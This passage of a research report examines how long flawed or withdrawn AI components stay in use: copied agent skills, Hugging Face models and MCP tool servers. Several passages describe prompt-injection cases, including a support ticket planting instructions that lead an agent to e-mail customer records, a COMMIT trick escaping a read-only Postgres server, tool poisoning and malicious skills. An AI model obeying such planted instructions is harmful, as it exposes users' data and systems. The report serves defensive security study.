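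Version numbers are also hard to get. The 2025 study *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* found about 320,000 public services for running models, including 155,423 that used Ollama and 6,077 that used vLLM. It sent test requests to 384 of the Ollama services, and only 9 returned their version number. Of the 362 vLLM services it tested, only 10 answered any request. There seems to be no public scan of vLLM versions.

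Bleeding Llama, a more recent flaw from 2026, would make a better test. SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* describes how it lets a stranger read users' prompts and access keys from Ollama's memory. Monthly scans from the day of the fix would show how quickly owners update, but none seem to have been published.

### Scans, warnings and gates on Hugging Face

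Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malicious code and shows warnings on a model's page. Owners can also gate a model, so users must accept conditions or give their details before downloading it. There seems to be no study of whether these measures make existing users stop using a model.

The scans look for dangerous code, not bad answers, so they would not have caught a toxic WizardLM-2. They also raise false alarms, which may teach users to ignore the warnings, as on npm. The warning on flair's popular model is a false alarm, but Kellas and colleagues could establish this only by reading through the library's code. The scans can miss real threats too. Kellas and colleagues built two models with hidden malicious code that got past two leading scanners.

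A gate on a model's download page affects only new downloads from that page. Gated models, which include many of Meta's Llama models, made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. But Meta's gate doesn't automatically apply to versions that other people upload, and a quantized version of Llama 3.2 was one of the ten most downloaded new models that year.

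## Agent templates and skills that users copy

A program lists the packages it depends on in a file, so an installer can fetch a new release, print a warning or reject a yanked version. A copied agent template or skill has no such link to its original, so someone has to apply each fix by hand.

Nearly all the data are about skills. A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains plain-language instructions and sometimes scripts. An AI agent loads the skill when a task seems to match and follows it with the user's permissions. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) reports that public GitHub repositories held at least 3.8 million such files by July 2026. About half were byte-for-byte copies of another file, and others were edited copies. There seem to be no comparable counts for larger agent templates, so applying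 the figures below to them is a guess, though a reasonable one, since people copy both in the same way.

### A permission corrected only at the source

Suppose the bicycle shop's template contains a skill for looking up orders. The top of the skill's file lists the tools the agent may use without asking permission. The author meant to allow one lookup script but allowed the whole command line, so an instruction hidden in a customer's e-mail could make the agent run any command on the shop's server.

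| Month | What happens | Author's original | Bicycle shop's copy | Repair shop's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | The bicycle shop copies the template | Any command | Any command | |
| April | The bicycle shop adds its returns policy | Any command | Any command | |
| May | A repair shop copies the bicycle shop's version and renames it | Any command | Any command | Any command |
| June | The author corrects the permission | One script | Any command | Any command |

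Neither shop hears about the correction. The bicycle shop can't just download the new version, because that would erase the returns policy. Somebody has to find the changed line and make the same change in the shop's copy. The repair shop may not know the author exists. Searching GitHub for exact copies of the faulty file would miss both shops' files, since they differ from the original.

Users' own edits can also make a skill less safe. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined 1,126 sets of edits in forks of six popular skill collections. Users weakened or removed a constraint in 9.2% of them and added a safety rule to the instructions in only 1.9%. A search for simple text patterns found added security-sensitive content, such as a reference to a file with passwords, in 18.6%. Lines that match these patterns are worth checking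 but are not necessarily harmful.

### How many copies follow their source

Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, used the edit history of public repositories to trace who copied skills from whom, across 2.2 million cases in which a repository acquired a skill. Only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source. When some repositories in a group with the same version changed it, the whole group moved to the same new version in 11.1% of cases. This happened more often when one owner had all the copies.

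Copies of copies should do worse still. If each copy takes over a fix from its own source with probability *p*, and has no other way of getting it, the share of copies with the fix after *g* generations is

$$p^{\,g}$$

With *p* at 0.209, the formula gives about 4% for the repair shop's generation and under 1% for the next. One skill, with guidelines for web design, reached 972 repositories over 12 generations. The formula is too pessimistic when people replace an old copy with a new one from somewhere else.

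The 20.9% figure depends on identifying the right source, which is difficult. Seddik's method found the true source in only 26.7% of the 1,534 folders where an installer had recorded it. The method usually picked a large catalog that had held the same skill earlier.

But a second study found almost the same rate using a different method. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) matched 2,462 skills in software projects to their originals on skills.sh, a public index. Owners had never changed 1,295 of these copies, but the originals of 40.2% of those, or about 521, had changed. For another 689, both the copy and the original had changed, and 429 of these copies had diverged from their originals. Of the roughly 1,210 copies whose originals had changed, 260, or 21%, may therefore have kept up with the changes.

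Even 21% could be too high for a fix like the one in the example. Gao and colleagues compared only the main text, and treated two versions as the same if they were at least 99% alike. The list of permitted tools is in the header, so a copy without the correction could be counted as up to date. But both studies count every kind of edit, and people might adopt a security fix more readily than a new paragraph, if they heard of it. Both studies also cover less than a year, so some of the copies may still be updated.

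Many copies probably have no active owner. Wu and colleagues excluded 60,748 of their initial 67,264 forks (90%) because nobody had pushed a change more than five minutes after the fork was created. Many of these are likely bookmarks that no agent has ever loaded.

A copy in a repository doesn't update itself. If an installer has recorded the source, a tool could check there for a newer version, but somebody still has to replace the file or automate the replacement. However, an unchanged skill can start to behave differently if its instructions tell the agent to fetch something from the internet. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, describes a skill that downloaded a list of financial products every time it ran and recommended them through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time, even if a user's copy of the skill stayed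 the same.

It is also unclear how often fixes at the source work. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of developers' security edits lowered the risk reported by a scanner. The study covers 84,200 skills with more than three commits each, so it leaves out the most neglected ones. But scanner errors may explain the result as much as ineffective edits do.

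### What scans of public skills found

Security scanners differ widely in the share of skills they flag. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared the security labels on three marketplaces, which flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers.

Independent scans differ nearly as much, mainly because they look for different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) counted any vulnerability, including those caused by carelessness. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, counted only skills they caught misbehaving. They ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated environments baited with fake passwords, and two of the researchers then reviewed the 762 that had done something notable. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds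 of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, reports that a third scan, by the security company Koi, covered everything on ClawHub.

| Scan | Skills | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Koi's audit of ClawHub | 2,857 | Malicious | 11.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious, confirmed by running the skill | 0.16% |

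The 0.16% is a minimum, since each test run lasted at most 60 seconds and malware can wait longer than that.

Holzbauer and colleagues argue that most flagged skills are false alarms. When they checked whether each of 2,887 flagged skills fitted the GitHub project around it, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This check works well for spotting malware, but a legitimate project with an overly broad permission would pass. It also needs a GitHub project for comparison. ClawHub, the marketplace with the worst record, hosts its skills itself, so the result is weak evidence about skills there.

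Carelessly flawed skills are therefore far more common than malicious ones. They probably also stay in use longer, because marketplaces remove malicious skills but usually leave flawed ones listed.

### How fast marketplaces removed malicious skills

Liu and colleagues found 157 malicious skills that had gone undetected for about three months, and reported them all to the two sites that listed them. By the time they submitted their paper, 147 were gone, and the other ten were removed later. Both sites index GitHub repositories, so removing an entry makes a skill harder to find but can leave its files on GitHub.

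OpenSourceMalware's *malicious clawhub skills target openclaw users* dates the first wave of malicious ClawHub uploads to January 27, 2026. According to *ASTELD* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. On February 3, Underhill reported Koi's count of 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to belong to one campaign. Later counts reached 824 and then 1,184. The marketplace was also growing quickly, so the malicious share fell from 12% in the first count to about 8% in the second.

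ClawHub responded with automatic scanning, and its staff can also hold or hide a listing after a user reports it, as ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked between February and May. The security company JFrog had publicly described one of them in March, but people could still download it in mid-May, at least six weeks later. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. *Technical Report* (2026) describes attackers who republish deleted skills under a new name or account.

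There seem to be no figures on how many computers still have a skill that a marketplace has removed. Uninstalling the skill may not be enough, because some early skills on ClawHub set up a scheduled task that kept the attacker's connection open after the user removed the skill.

Holzbauer and colleagues found that marketplaces still listed 21,800 skills that no longer existed in the linked repositories. A stranger could have taken over the addresses of seven abandoned repositories, as with the old account names on Hugging Face. Those repositories were linked to 121 skills, one with more than 1,000 installations.

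Seddik tested how much checking skills before they spread would help. Reviewing the 100 repositories that others seemed most likely to copy from would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 repositories with the most GitHub stars. Even a list chosen with hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter, because roughly half of the risky adoptions involved new skills.

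### What happens to copied code over several years

Skills are too new for anyone to have tracked a copy for two years. The long-term evidence comes from ordinary source code copied between projects, and it applies to skills only by analogy.

The largest study is *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched a database of public code for every commit that had copied a file with a known vulnerability into another project, and found 17,314. In 47% of cases, the exact corrected file later appeared in the project. In 84%, somebody had at least changed the vulnerable file, though the change may not have removed the flaw.

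Where the researchers could see both the original fix and a later change to the copy, the median delay was 640 days, or 21 months. That figure leaves out copies nobody changed, so even if every change was a real repair, it took longer than that for half of all the copies to be safe. Under the stricter test, fewer than half ever were. By comparison, half of the npm packages in the study by Decan and colleagues had dealt with a vulnerable dependency after 14 months.

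Maintainers can hardly act on a flaw in a copied file if they don't know where the file came from. In a separate sample of 690,500 copying events, only 4.3% left a usable record of the origin and 2% recorded a version. The Point Cloud Library, which processes 3D scans, contained a flawed piece of the compression library zlib for nearly nine years after the flaw became known. Careful maintainers can respond much faster. GDAL, a library for map data, adopted a fix for its copied image code in three days, though its users waited at least 61 days for a release.

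Smaller studies found even fewer repairs:

- *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (2019) checked 287 GitHub files containing vulnerable code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Developers had fixed 34 of them, or 12%.
- *Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage* (2021) looked for a flawed file from the compression library LZ4. It turned up in 36,284 projects, and the corrected file in 12,042. Many of the vulnerable projects were old forks that nobody maintained.

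Telling owners that their copy is vulnerable often doesn't get it fixed. For *VulCoCo* (2025), researchers sent 400 ready-made fixes to 284 projects with vulnerable copies, and maintainers merged 75 (19%), compared with 57% in the Dependabot study. Several maintainers in the *VulCoCo* study first wanted proof that the flaw affected their own program, which is hard to provide for copied code.

The results for skills could be better or worse than this. Skills are short, and an agent could compare a copy with its original in seconds. But vulnerability databases seldom list flaws in skills, so there is often no public fix date to start looking from.

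### Coding models that recommend old packages

A coding model learns from code that was public before its training ended, so it can bring an old package into a new project. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) gave about 439,000 programming requests to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 3.1, and checked every package and web address in the answers.

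| What the models recommended | Lowest and highest share among the four models |
|---|---|
| Packages whose owners had deprecated them | 2.6–4.7% |
| Web resources that were missing from the address given | 13–23% |
| Web resources with a known vulnerability in that version | 4.6–7.0% |

Some of the missing resources probably never existed, since all four models also invented package names. More packages had probably been abandoned than the figure for deprecated packages shows, because it counts only those their owners had marked as deprecated.

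To reduce invented packages, Li and Gao also had GPT-4o-mini list the packages in its answer, classify each as real or invented, and rewrite the code using only those it had classified as real. Invented packages fell from about 7.5% to 3.6% of the total. This method doesn't filter out deprecated packages or parsejson, because they do exist.

Looking packages up in the registry is more promising. Li and Gao found the deprecated packages that way, and they propose running the same check on a model's answers before a developer sees them, but they did not measure how much it would help. A lookup can reveal a deprecation notice or a newer version, but it would miss abandoned packages that nobody has marked as deprecated.

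All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current coding agents do. They are still relevant to anyone running a downloaded copy of Llama 3.1, because without a lookup it will keep recommending the packages in its training data for as long as the copy is in use.

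## Tool servers with known flaws

The bicycle shop's assistant looks up orders through a tool server. How long a flaw in that server lasts depends mostly on whether the shop runs it as a package, a container image, a copied folder of code or a service hosted by another company. Most studies of tool servers checked them only once, so the evidence on how long flawed servers stay in use comes from a few individual cases and some repeated checks of remote servers.

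### Five ways to run a tool server

An application that uses MCP needs a list of its tool servers, with a start command or a web address for each. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found that 85.2% of 1,723 such applications keep this list in a file, but the file has no standard name. An update bot therefore can't look for it by name, as it can for package.json, which lists a JavaScript project's npm dependencies.

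| How the server runs | How a fix reaches it |
|---|---|
| A start command without a version number | The next fresh download brings the newest release |
| A start command with an exact version | Somebody changes the number in the settings file |
| A container image | Somebody fetches or builds a newer image and restarts the server |
| A fork of the source code | Somebody copies the fix into the fork |
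| A remote server that another company runs | The operator installs it for all users at once |

The start commands in the first two rows usually use npx or uvx, which download a package from npm or PyPI and run it in one step. A command without a version number works like a floating requirement, though npx can also reuse a copy it saved earlier. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) examined 1,063 coding-agent setups with MCP settings and found at least one unpinned package in 24.5% of them. Some of the others may have no packages to pin because they use only remote servers or their own code.

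The official Model Context Protocol documentation tells users to pin a package to an exact version and to change the pin when a security fix comes out. It adds that the pin doesn't cover the package's own dependencies. As with libraries, updating the pin works only if somebody hears about the fix.

With a remote server, the shop has nothing to update, but it also can't delay a change and may not be able to tell whether the operator has installed a fix. Tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and recent versions of tool servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%.

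### The Postgres server

Anthropic, which created MCP, published a set of reference servers to show what the protocol can do. One of them lets an AI model read a PostgreSQL database without changing it. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how it was meant to work:

1. The server opens a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL refuses all changes to the data.
2. It runs the model's query.
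3. It cancels the transaction.

The flaw is that the query can contain several commands separated by semicolons. If the first command is COMMIT, it ends the read-only transaction, and PostgreSQL runs the rest with all the rights of the database account. If the bicycle shop used this server, a customer could send an e-mail asking the assistant to run COMMIT followed by a command that deletes every table. The assistant might refuse, but the server would not block the commands.

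The fix takes only a few lines of code, which make the server send the query as a prepared statement, which can hold only one command, and close the connection afterwards. Users can also protect themselves by giving the server a read-only database account, but this doesn't prevent a second attack, in which the query sets the time limit on a shared connection to one millisecond so that other people's queries fail.

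| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2024 | Anthropic publishes the first version, which has the flaw |
| November 27, 2024 | A security researcher reports it |
| April 1, 2025 | A Datadog engineer reports it independently and supplies a patch |
| April 9, 2025 | Zed Industries, which maintains a fork, receives the patch and releases a fixed version the same day |
| May 29, 2025 | Anthropic fixes its source code and archives the server |
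| July 10, 2025 | Anthropic deprecates the server |

The fix reached Anthropic's source code 183 days after the first report, but it never reached npm, where the newest version is still the vulnerable 0.6.2. Users therefore get the flaw whether they pin that version or accept the latest one, and the only remedy is to switch to another package, as with parsejson. Parsejson had no fix to publish, but Anthropic, an active company, had one and archived the project without releasing it.

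One more release with a fix could have protected many users. The package's instructions, which Socket's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* reproduces, give a start command without a version number, so anyone who had copied it would have received the fix with the next fresh download, even without reading a warning.

The download figures show no sign that deprecation reduced use of the package. Ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* recorded 81,935 monthly downloads in mid-2025, before the package was marked as deprecated, and 89,487 afterward. The table converts both to weekly figures.

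| Period | npm downloads per week | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, before deprecation | About 19,000 | Ecosyste.ms |
| August 2025 | 21,000 | Datadog Security Labs |
| After deprecation, exact date unclear | About 21,000 | Ecosyste.ms |
| 2026, first reading | 61,057 | Socket |
| 2026, second reading | 63,270 | Socket |

Every version on npm has the flaw, so all of these downloads are of vulnerable code. As with Log4j, though, download counts don't measure the number of users, and automated downloads have probably grown along with MCP. Downloads kept growing after the deprecation, but we can't tell whether the deprecation slowed that growth without figures for a similar server that nobody deprecated.

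npm's warning may also be easier to miss here than with ordinary packages, because an AI application typically runs npx in the background, where the user may never see the output.

Some replacements have few downloads. Socket's *@yawlabs/postgres-mcp* lists 741 weekly downloads for one of them in August 2026. That replacement's makers put the old server's downloads at about 20,000 a week, but they may be repeating Datadog's figure from a year earlier. Another replacement, which the directory Glama recommends for simple queries, has 1,365 downloads in a typical week. These numbers don't show how many users have left the old server, because some may have moved to remote servers or to ones that aren't on npm.

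### The SQLite server and its forks

Anthropic archived its reference server for SQLite, a small database program, on the same day as its Postgres server. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes a similar flaw in the SQLite server. The server inserts outside text directly into a database command, so an attacker can write text that adds other commands.

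Trend Micro's example is a company that stores support tickets in the database. An attacker submits a ticket whose text closes the first record and creates a second one, marked as open, with instructions for an AI agent. When the support agent later works through the open tickets, it trusts these instructions and e-mails a file of customer records to the attacker. The attack requires both the flaw in the server and the agent's trust in the database.

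Trend Micro reported the flaw on June 11, 2025, 13 days after the archiving. Anthropic replied that the server was an archived demonstration and that the flaw was out of scope, and it planned no patch. Trend Micro notes that Anthropic clearly advertised the code as a reference implementation not meant for production use. That is a fair defence of the decision, but it doesn't protect anyone who used the server in production.

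The article says that people had forked the server more than 5,000 times, and infers that the flawed code is now in thousands of AI agents. The fork count is a poor measure of that because GitHub counts forks of a whole repository, and this one held all the reference servers. According to Ecosyste.ms, the repository already had 660 forks in December 2024, a month after its release. Somebody who forked it to change the file server also got the SQLite server, perhaps without noticing. Many forks are never changed or run, as the study of copied skills found. But the count also leaves out everyone who installed the server as a package or copied the folder by hand.

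Nobody seems to have checked how many of the forks have fixed the flaw. Fork owners can't get the fix from Anthropic, so each owner has to find and rewrite the unsafe commands.

Archived reference servers also remain in the settings files of active projects. For *MCP-Eco* (2026), Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues collected 9,200 entries from public settings files, completing the data set in June 2026. In one example, the settings file of RedisInsight, a program for managing databases, starts Anthropic's old reference server for GitHub, although that server is no longer on the official list of maintained servers. The paper still presents the file as a setup that an engineer could consult. Its data could show how often projects pin their servers, but the paper leaves that analysis to other researchers.

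Anthropic responded differently to several flaws in its Git server, a reference server that it still maintained. An attacker could combine these flaws with other tools to run code on the user's computer. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* reports that Anthropic fixed them in version 2025.12.18. There seem to be no public figures on downloads by version after the fix, so the half-life of the flawed versions is unknown even in this simpler case.

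Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting sqlite-mcp package* (2026) describes another unpublished fix, this one for a Python server unrelated to the Postgres server. The maintainer had corrected the source code by early May 2026 but had not yet released the correction.

### How many listed servers are real projects

Much of what MCP directories list isn't software anyone would use. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol*, crawled six marketplaces between July and September 2025 and found 16,950 different server entries. They discarded 8,890 of them (52.4%) as placeholders, unchanged forks, abandoned projects or other entries of little value. In a manual check of 500 entries, their filter was right about invalid servers 93.5% of the time.

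The paper's summary lists more than half the projects as placeholders, forks or abandoned, without a count for each group. Probably few were classed as abandoned, because the filter requires a project's last change to be more than 12 months old, and MCP had existed for less than ten months when the crawl ended.

Another figure from the paper is doubtful for the same reason. Guo and colleagues report that 21.9% of the 8,060 servers that passed the filter had been inactive for more than a year. Their own rule should have removed these servers, and a project last changed before MCP was public can't have been written for it. The figure may include older projects that the crawl mistook for tool servers, so it isn't a reliable rate of abandonment.

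### Why scanner results are not rates of vulnerability

Flaw rates in scans of tool servers range from about 7% to nearly 97%, depending mostly on the scanner. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,899 open-source servers and found ordinary security vulnerabilities in 7.2%, even though the projects scored well on measures of health. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) built the largest collection, MCPZoo, by automatically getting servers from public repositories to run. It has 64,611 unique servers, of which more than 37,288 can be tested while running.

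Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky, but when Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were real. Different scanners also gave conflicting results. The share of false alerts doesn't give the share of safe servers, because a server can have many alerts and is vulnerable if even one of them is real.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, shows how to correct for false alarms. He scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry, a public list that anyone can publish to, and then checked 42 findings of each type by hand. If the scanner finds a type of flaw in *k* of *n* servers, and a share *ρ* of the checked findings are real, the corrected share is

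$$\frac{k}{n}\cdot\rho$$

The scanner flagged 152 servers for command injection, but only 7 of the 42 findings checked were real. Correcting for false positives lowers the share of servers with this flaw from 1.06% to 0.18%. The share with any serious flaw falls from 11.1% to roughly 7.6%, mostly servers that accept requests over the network without proper protection. One person judged all the findings, and the method detects only flaws that match a known pattern.

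The security company TrendAI got a much higher figure with an AI-based audit. Its *Stars Don’t Save You* reports problems other than missing authentication in 2,259 of 9,695 servers, or 23%. An earlier article about the audit, Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, says only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable. The 23% is therefore better read as the share of servers that need checking.

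The studies disagree most about tool poisoning, in which a server hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. Hasan and colleagues report it in 5.5% of servers, while Kraishan found no case in 14,353. A gap this large probably comes mainly from what each scanner counts as tool poisoning, although the studies also cover different servers and Kraishan's scanner can't recognise disguised instructions.

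Popularity and official badges are little help in choosing a safe server. TrendAI found that servers verified by directories had about as many problems on average as the rest. Repositories with no commits of their own had the highest average. These are mostly copies and forks that inherit the original's flaws. In Kraishan's data, archived repositories had 52% higher odds of a serious finding than others of similar size, age and popularity. Code changes in the past 180 days made no clear difference.

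Far fewer flaws have been reported publicly. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* found 53 known vulnerabilities across 45 servers in the main US vulnerability database and in 100 GitHub projects, as of February 2026. To estimate a half-life for such flaws, researchers need the date of each fix and data on which versions people use afterwards. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) compiled 24 validated cases, 14 of them critical, but most records have no exact publication date.

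### Remote servers that anyone can reach

Remote servers are easier to observe than local ones because they respond over the internet. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 28,715 possible servers using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices. They sent each one the message that normally opens an MCP connection, and 7,973 gave a valid response. In a sample of 100, only one was not a real tool server.

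Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools to anyone, without authentication. Installing a newer version may not change this, because it depends on how the operator set up the server. The researchers examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was an internal company system that let strangers read more than 5,000 records with customers' names, addresses and telephone numbers.

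Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that use OAuth, a standard way of letting a program act for a user without the user's password. Every server had at least one flaw in its login process. The researchers reported the confirmed flaws to the operators. A second test of the same servers would show how quickly operators of remote servers fix known flaws, but none seems to have been published.

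### What happens to remote servers over time

Many remote servers disappear without anyone withdrawing them for safety. *MCPEvol-Bench* tracked a set of remote servers for twelve weeks, during which the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. If they kept failing at that rate, the number of working servers would halve in about 23 weeks:

$$\frac{11}{\log_2(72.7/52.0)} \approx 23$$

The most common error was "Bad Request", which means the server was running but rejected the message. Some of these servers may have changed in a way that the test program couldn't handle but still worked for other users.

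Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of change over time in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*. They contacted a random sample of 1,000 remote servers from the official registry on October 24 and again on November 24, 2026. The number they couldn't reach rose from 40 to 119, or from 40 to 72 without one host that accounted for 47 of the November failures. Most failures seem to last, since 34 of the 40 servers that were unreachable in October were still unreachable a month later.

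Of the 626 servers that returned a usable response in October, 68 (11%) were unreachable in November. At that rate, half would be unreachable in six months. But 46 of the 68 shared one host, and one operator's problem can take dozens of servers offline together. Without that host, the loss was 22 of 580 (3.8%), and half would be unreachable in about 18 months. Both estimates are based on only one month of data.

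Exposure depends more on how quickly operators update the servers that stay online than on servers disappearing, which removes flawed and sound ones alike. Wang and colleagues measured how quickly operators updated after a change to the protocol itself. On July 28, 2026, MCP dropped the opening exchange of messages that earlier versions required, and servers had to add support for the new method.

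Of 422 servers that had shown only the old method in October and could be compared in November, 27 (6.4%) had added the new one. Sixteen of these were under one domain, so a single operator probably updated them together. Seventeen of the 27 had required a login when first checked for the new method, so they may already have supported it. Excluding all servers that had required a login at that check leaves 10 of 386, or 2.6%. If updates continued at these rates, half the servers would have the new method in 10 to 26 months.

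Operators have little reason to hurry, because the old method still works and MCP has set no date for ending it. A security fix is more urgent, so these figures probably overstate how long a serious flaw would last on a server whose operator knows about it. Many operators do update their software. In November, 99 of the same 422 servers (23%) reported a different version number for their own software. However, the same active servers may account for most of the updates each month, and a changed version number doesn't show whether the update fixed anything.

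Some servers also appear to run old software. When Wang and colleagues requested the November 2025 protocol version, 185 (35%) of the 523 servers that accepted the old method in November 2026 answered with an even older one. Seventeen used the original version from 2024. Some of these servers may be new but built with old code, so the 35% can't be taken as the share of operators who failed to update.

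### What registries and directories do with withdrawn servers

An entry in the official MCP registry can be active, deprecated or deleted, but an active entry doesn't necessarily work. Of the 86 sampled servers that stopped returning a usable response between October and November, 78 were still in the registry at the same address, five were no longer listed, and three had moved to a new address.

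Few entries leave the registry. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked it from April 30 to July 28, 2026, while the number of active servers grew from 3,510 to 18,966. In that time 19,099 different names appeared, so only 133 (0.7%) were no longer active at the end. Three quarters of the entries never changed, though many were there for only part of the period. According to Kraishan, by August the entries for 2,548 servers pointed to code repositories that no longer existed or weren't public.

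Removing an entry from the registry has limited effect because the registry holds descriptions and addresses, while the software is on npm, PyPI, GitHub or the operator's own computers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) explains that many directories, such as PulseMCP and MCP Market, work the same way. Smithery and a few others also host servers, so they could stop serving a dangerous one.

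Glama keeps archived servers in its directory and shows the warnings their owners wrote. Its *MCP-Brave-Search* page warns that the code is archived and has no security guarantees, and its *PostgreSQL MCP Server (Python)* page warns that security patches will not be applied. Both warnings come from the projects' README files, so visitors get less information when an owner stops work without writing one. Glama's comparison page also gives the date of a server's last change, which may help people who have not yet chosen a server.

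Users who have already chosen a server have little reason to visit these pages. Their application reads the start command or address from its own settings file and can keep using it whatever the registry lists. Kraishan found 370 servers whose owners had changed the registered address to a different host, 4.2% of the servers with more than one version. MCP provides no way to notify existing users of such a change. Most of the changes were probably routine, but an application that saved the old address may keep contacting a host the owner has left, and one that looks up the name again may connect to the new host without asking the user.

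He recommends that applications remember which host they first connected to and ask the user before accepting another. No study seems to have measured how many applications show a server's registry status, or whether a deprecated or deleted entry leads anyone to stop using the server.

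## Estimates of how long each kind of component stays in use

Nobody seems to have followed the users of a withdrawn AI model, agent template or tool server for as long as two years. Software packages have longer records, so these estimates start from a simple model of how people stop using a package and adjust it for each kind of component.

The model's main quantity is again the survival function *S(t)*, the share of a withdrawn version's original users who still use it after time *t*.

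### Constant decay

If users leave at a constant rate and stay for an average time *m*, then

$$S(t) = e^{-t/m}$$

and the half-life is *m* ln 2, or about 0.69*m*. No registry publishes *m*. The nearest thing is the mean post-fix exposure time that Rahman and colleagues calculated for each registry.

| Registry | *m* | Half-life | Left after one year | Left after two years | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
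| npm | 962 days | 667 days | 68% | 47% | 684 days |
| PyPI | 436 days | 302 days | 43% | 19% | 425 days |
| Cargo | 366 days | 254 days | 37% | 14% | 422 days |

These values are rough because each package's post-fix exposure time is an average over its dependencies, and the means leave out packages that were never exposed.

The last column gives a quick check on the shape of the curve, because constant decay makes the standard deviation equal to the mean. PyPI's standard deviation matches its mean, and Cargo's comes fairly close. Rahman and colleagues also found that an exponential curve fitted their data best among several standard curves. But npm's standard deviation is nearly 30% below its mean. That may come from the averaging, since averages vary less than individual delays. If it doesn't, it would mean that few packages leave early. A more flexible curve, the gamma distribution, would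 leave 82% after one year and 55% after two if given npm's mean and standard deviation.

### What newer studies show about the shape

Constant decay also fails to fit the data for Java, but in the other direction. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) measured how long packages on Maven Central took to get rid of a vulnerable dependency after the flaw became public. Direct dependents took 429 days on average, with a standard deviation of 759 days. Constant decay with that mean would give a median of 297 days, but the actual median was 140, and a quarter of direct dependents took more than 450.

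The researchers fitted four curves to the data and rejected the exponential. They preferred the gamma distribution, although the Weibull distribution fitted better on one of their two measures. Under both curves, users leave quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Both probably understate how many users stay for a long time, because the data include only packages that were eventually fixed.

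Components also stay in use longer at deeper levels of the dependency graph. The median rose from 140 days for direct dependents to 334 days one level further down and 676 days at the fifth level. The median time for any one step stayed near 40 days after the first level, so maintainers at the deeper levels were not slower. The delays add up because each maintainer has to wait for the one before.

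Package data is still only indirect evidence of what software is running. Kumar (2026), in *Who Patches the Lightning Network?*, studied programs in use on the Lightning Network, a payment network built on Bitcoin. Its computers, called nodes, announce which features they support but not which version they run. Kumar matched these features to the source code of every release to estimate each node's version, and followed the nodes through 814 daily snapshots between May 2023 and October 2026. Some nodes running a program called Core Lightning include the version in their name, and the estimate was correct in 132 of 136 such cases. Kumar could check the method only indirectly for LND, the more common program.

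Half of the LND nodes on an older version upgraded within 88 days of a new release. After a year, 24% still had not upgraded, compared with the roughly 6% expected if nodes had kept upgrading at a constant rate.

Older research on servers shows the same pattern. According to Nappa and colleagues, Rescorla's study of a 2002 flaw in OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections, modelled patching as decay at a constant rate, with a half-life of 6.3 days. At that rate, about 21% of servers would still be vulnerable after two weeks, but according to Kumar, Rescorla found that more than two thirds were. The two figures are compatible if the half-life describes only the servers whose owners patched in the first wave.

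### Active and dormant users

A model with active and dormant users can produce this shape. The simple version assumes that dormant users never leave. If they do leave, but with a long half-life *H*, the formula becomes

$$S(t) = (1-d)\cdot 2^{-t/h} + d\cdot 2^{-t/H}$$

where *d* is the dormant share and *h* the half-life of the active users, as before. The table assumes that dormant users never leave, and compares the effect of halving the active half-life with that of halving the dormant share.

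| | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 30%, *h* = 12 months | 65% | 48% | 32% |
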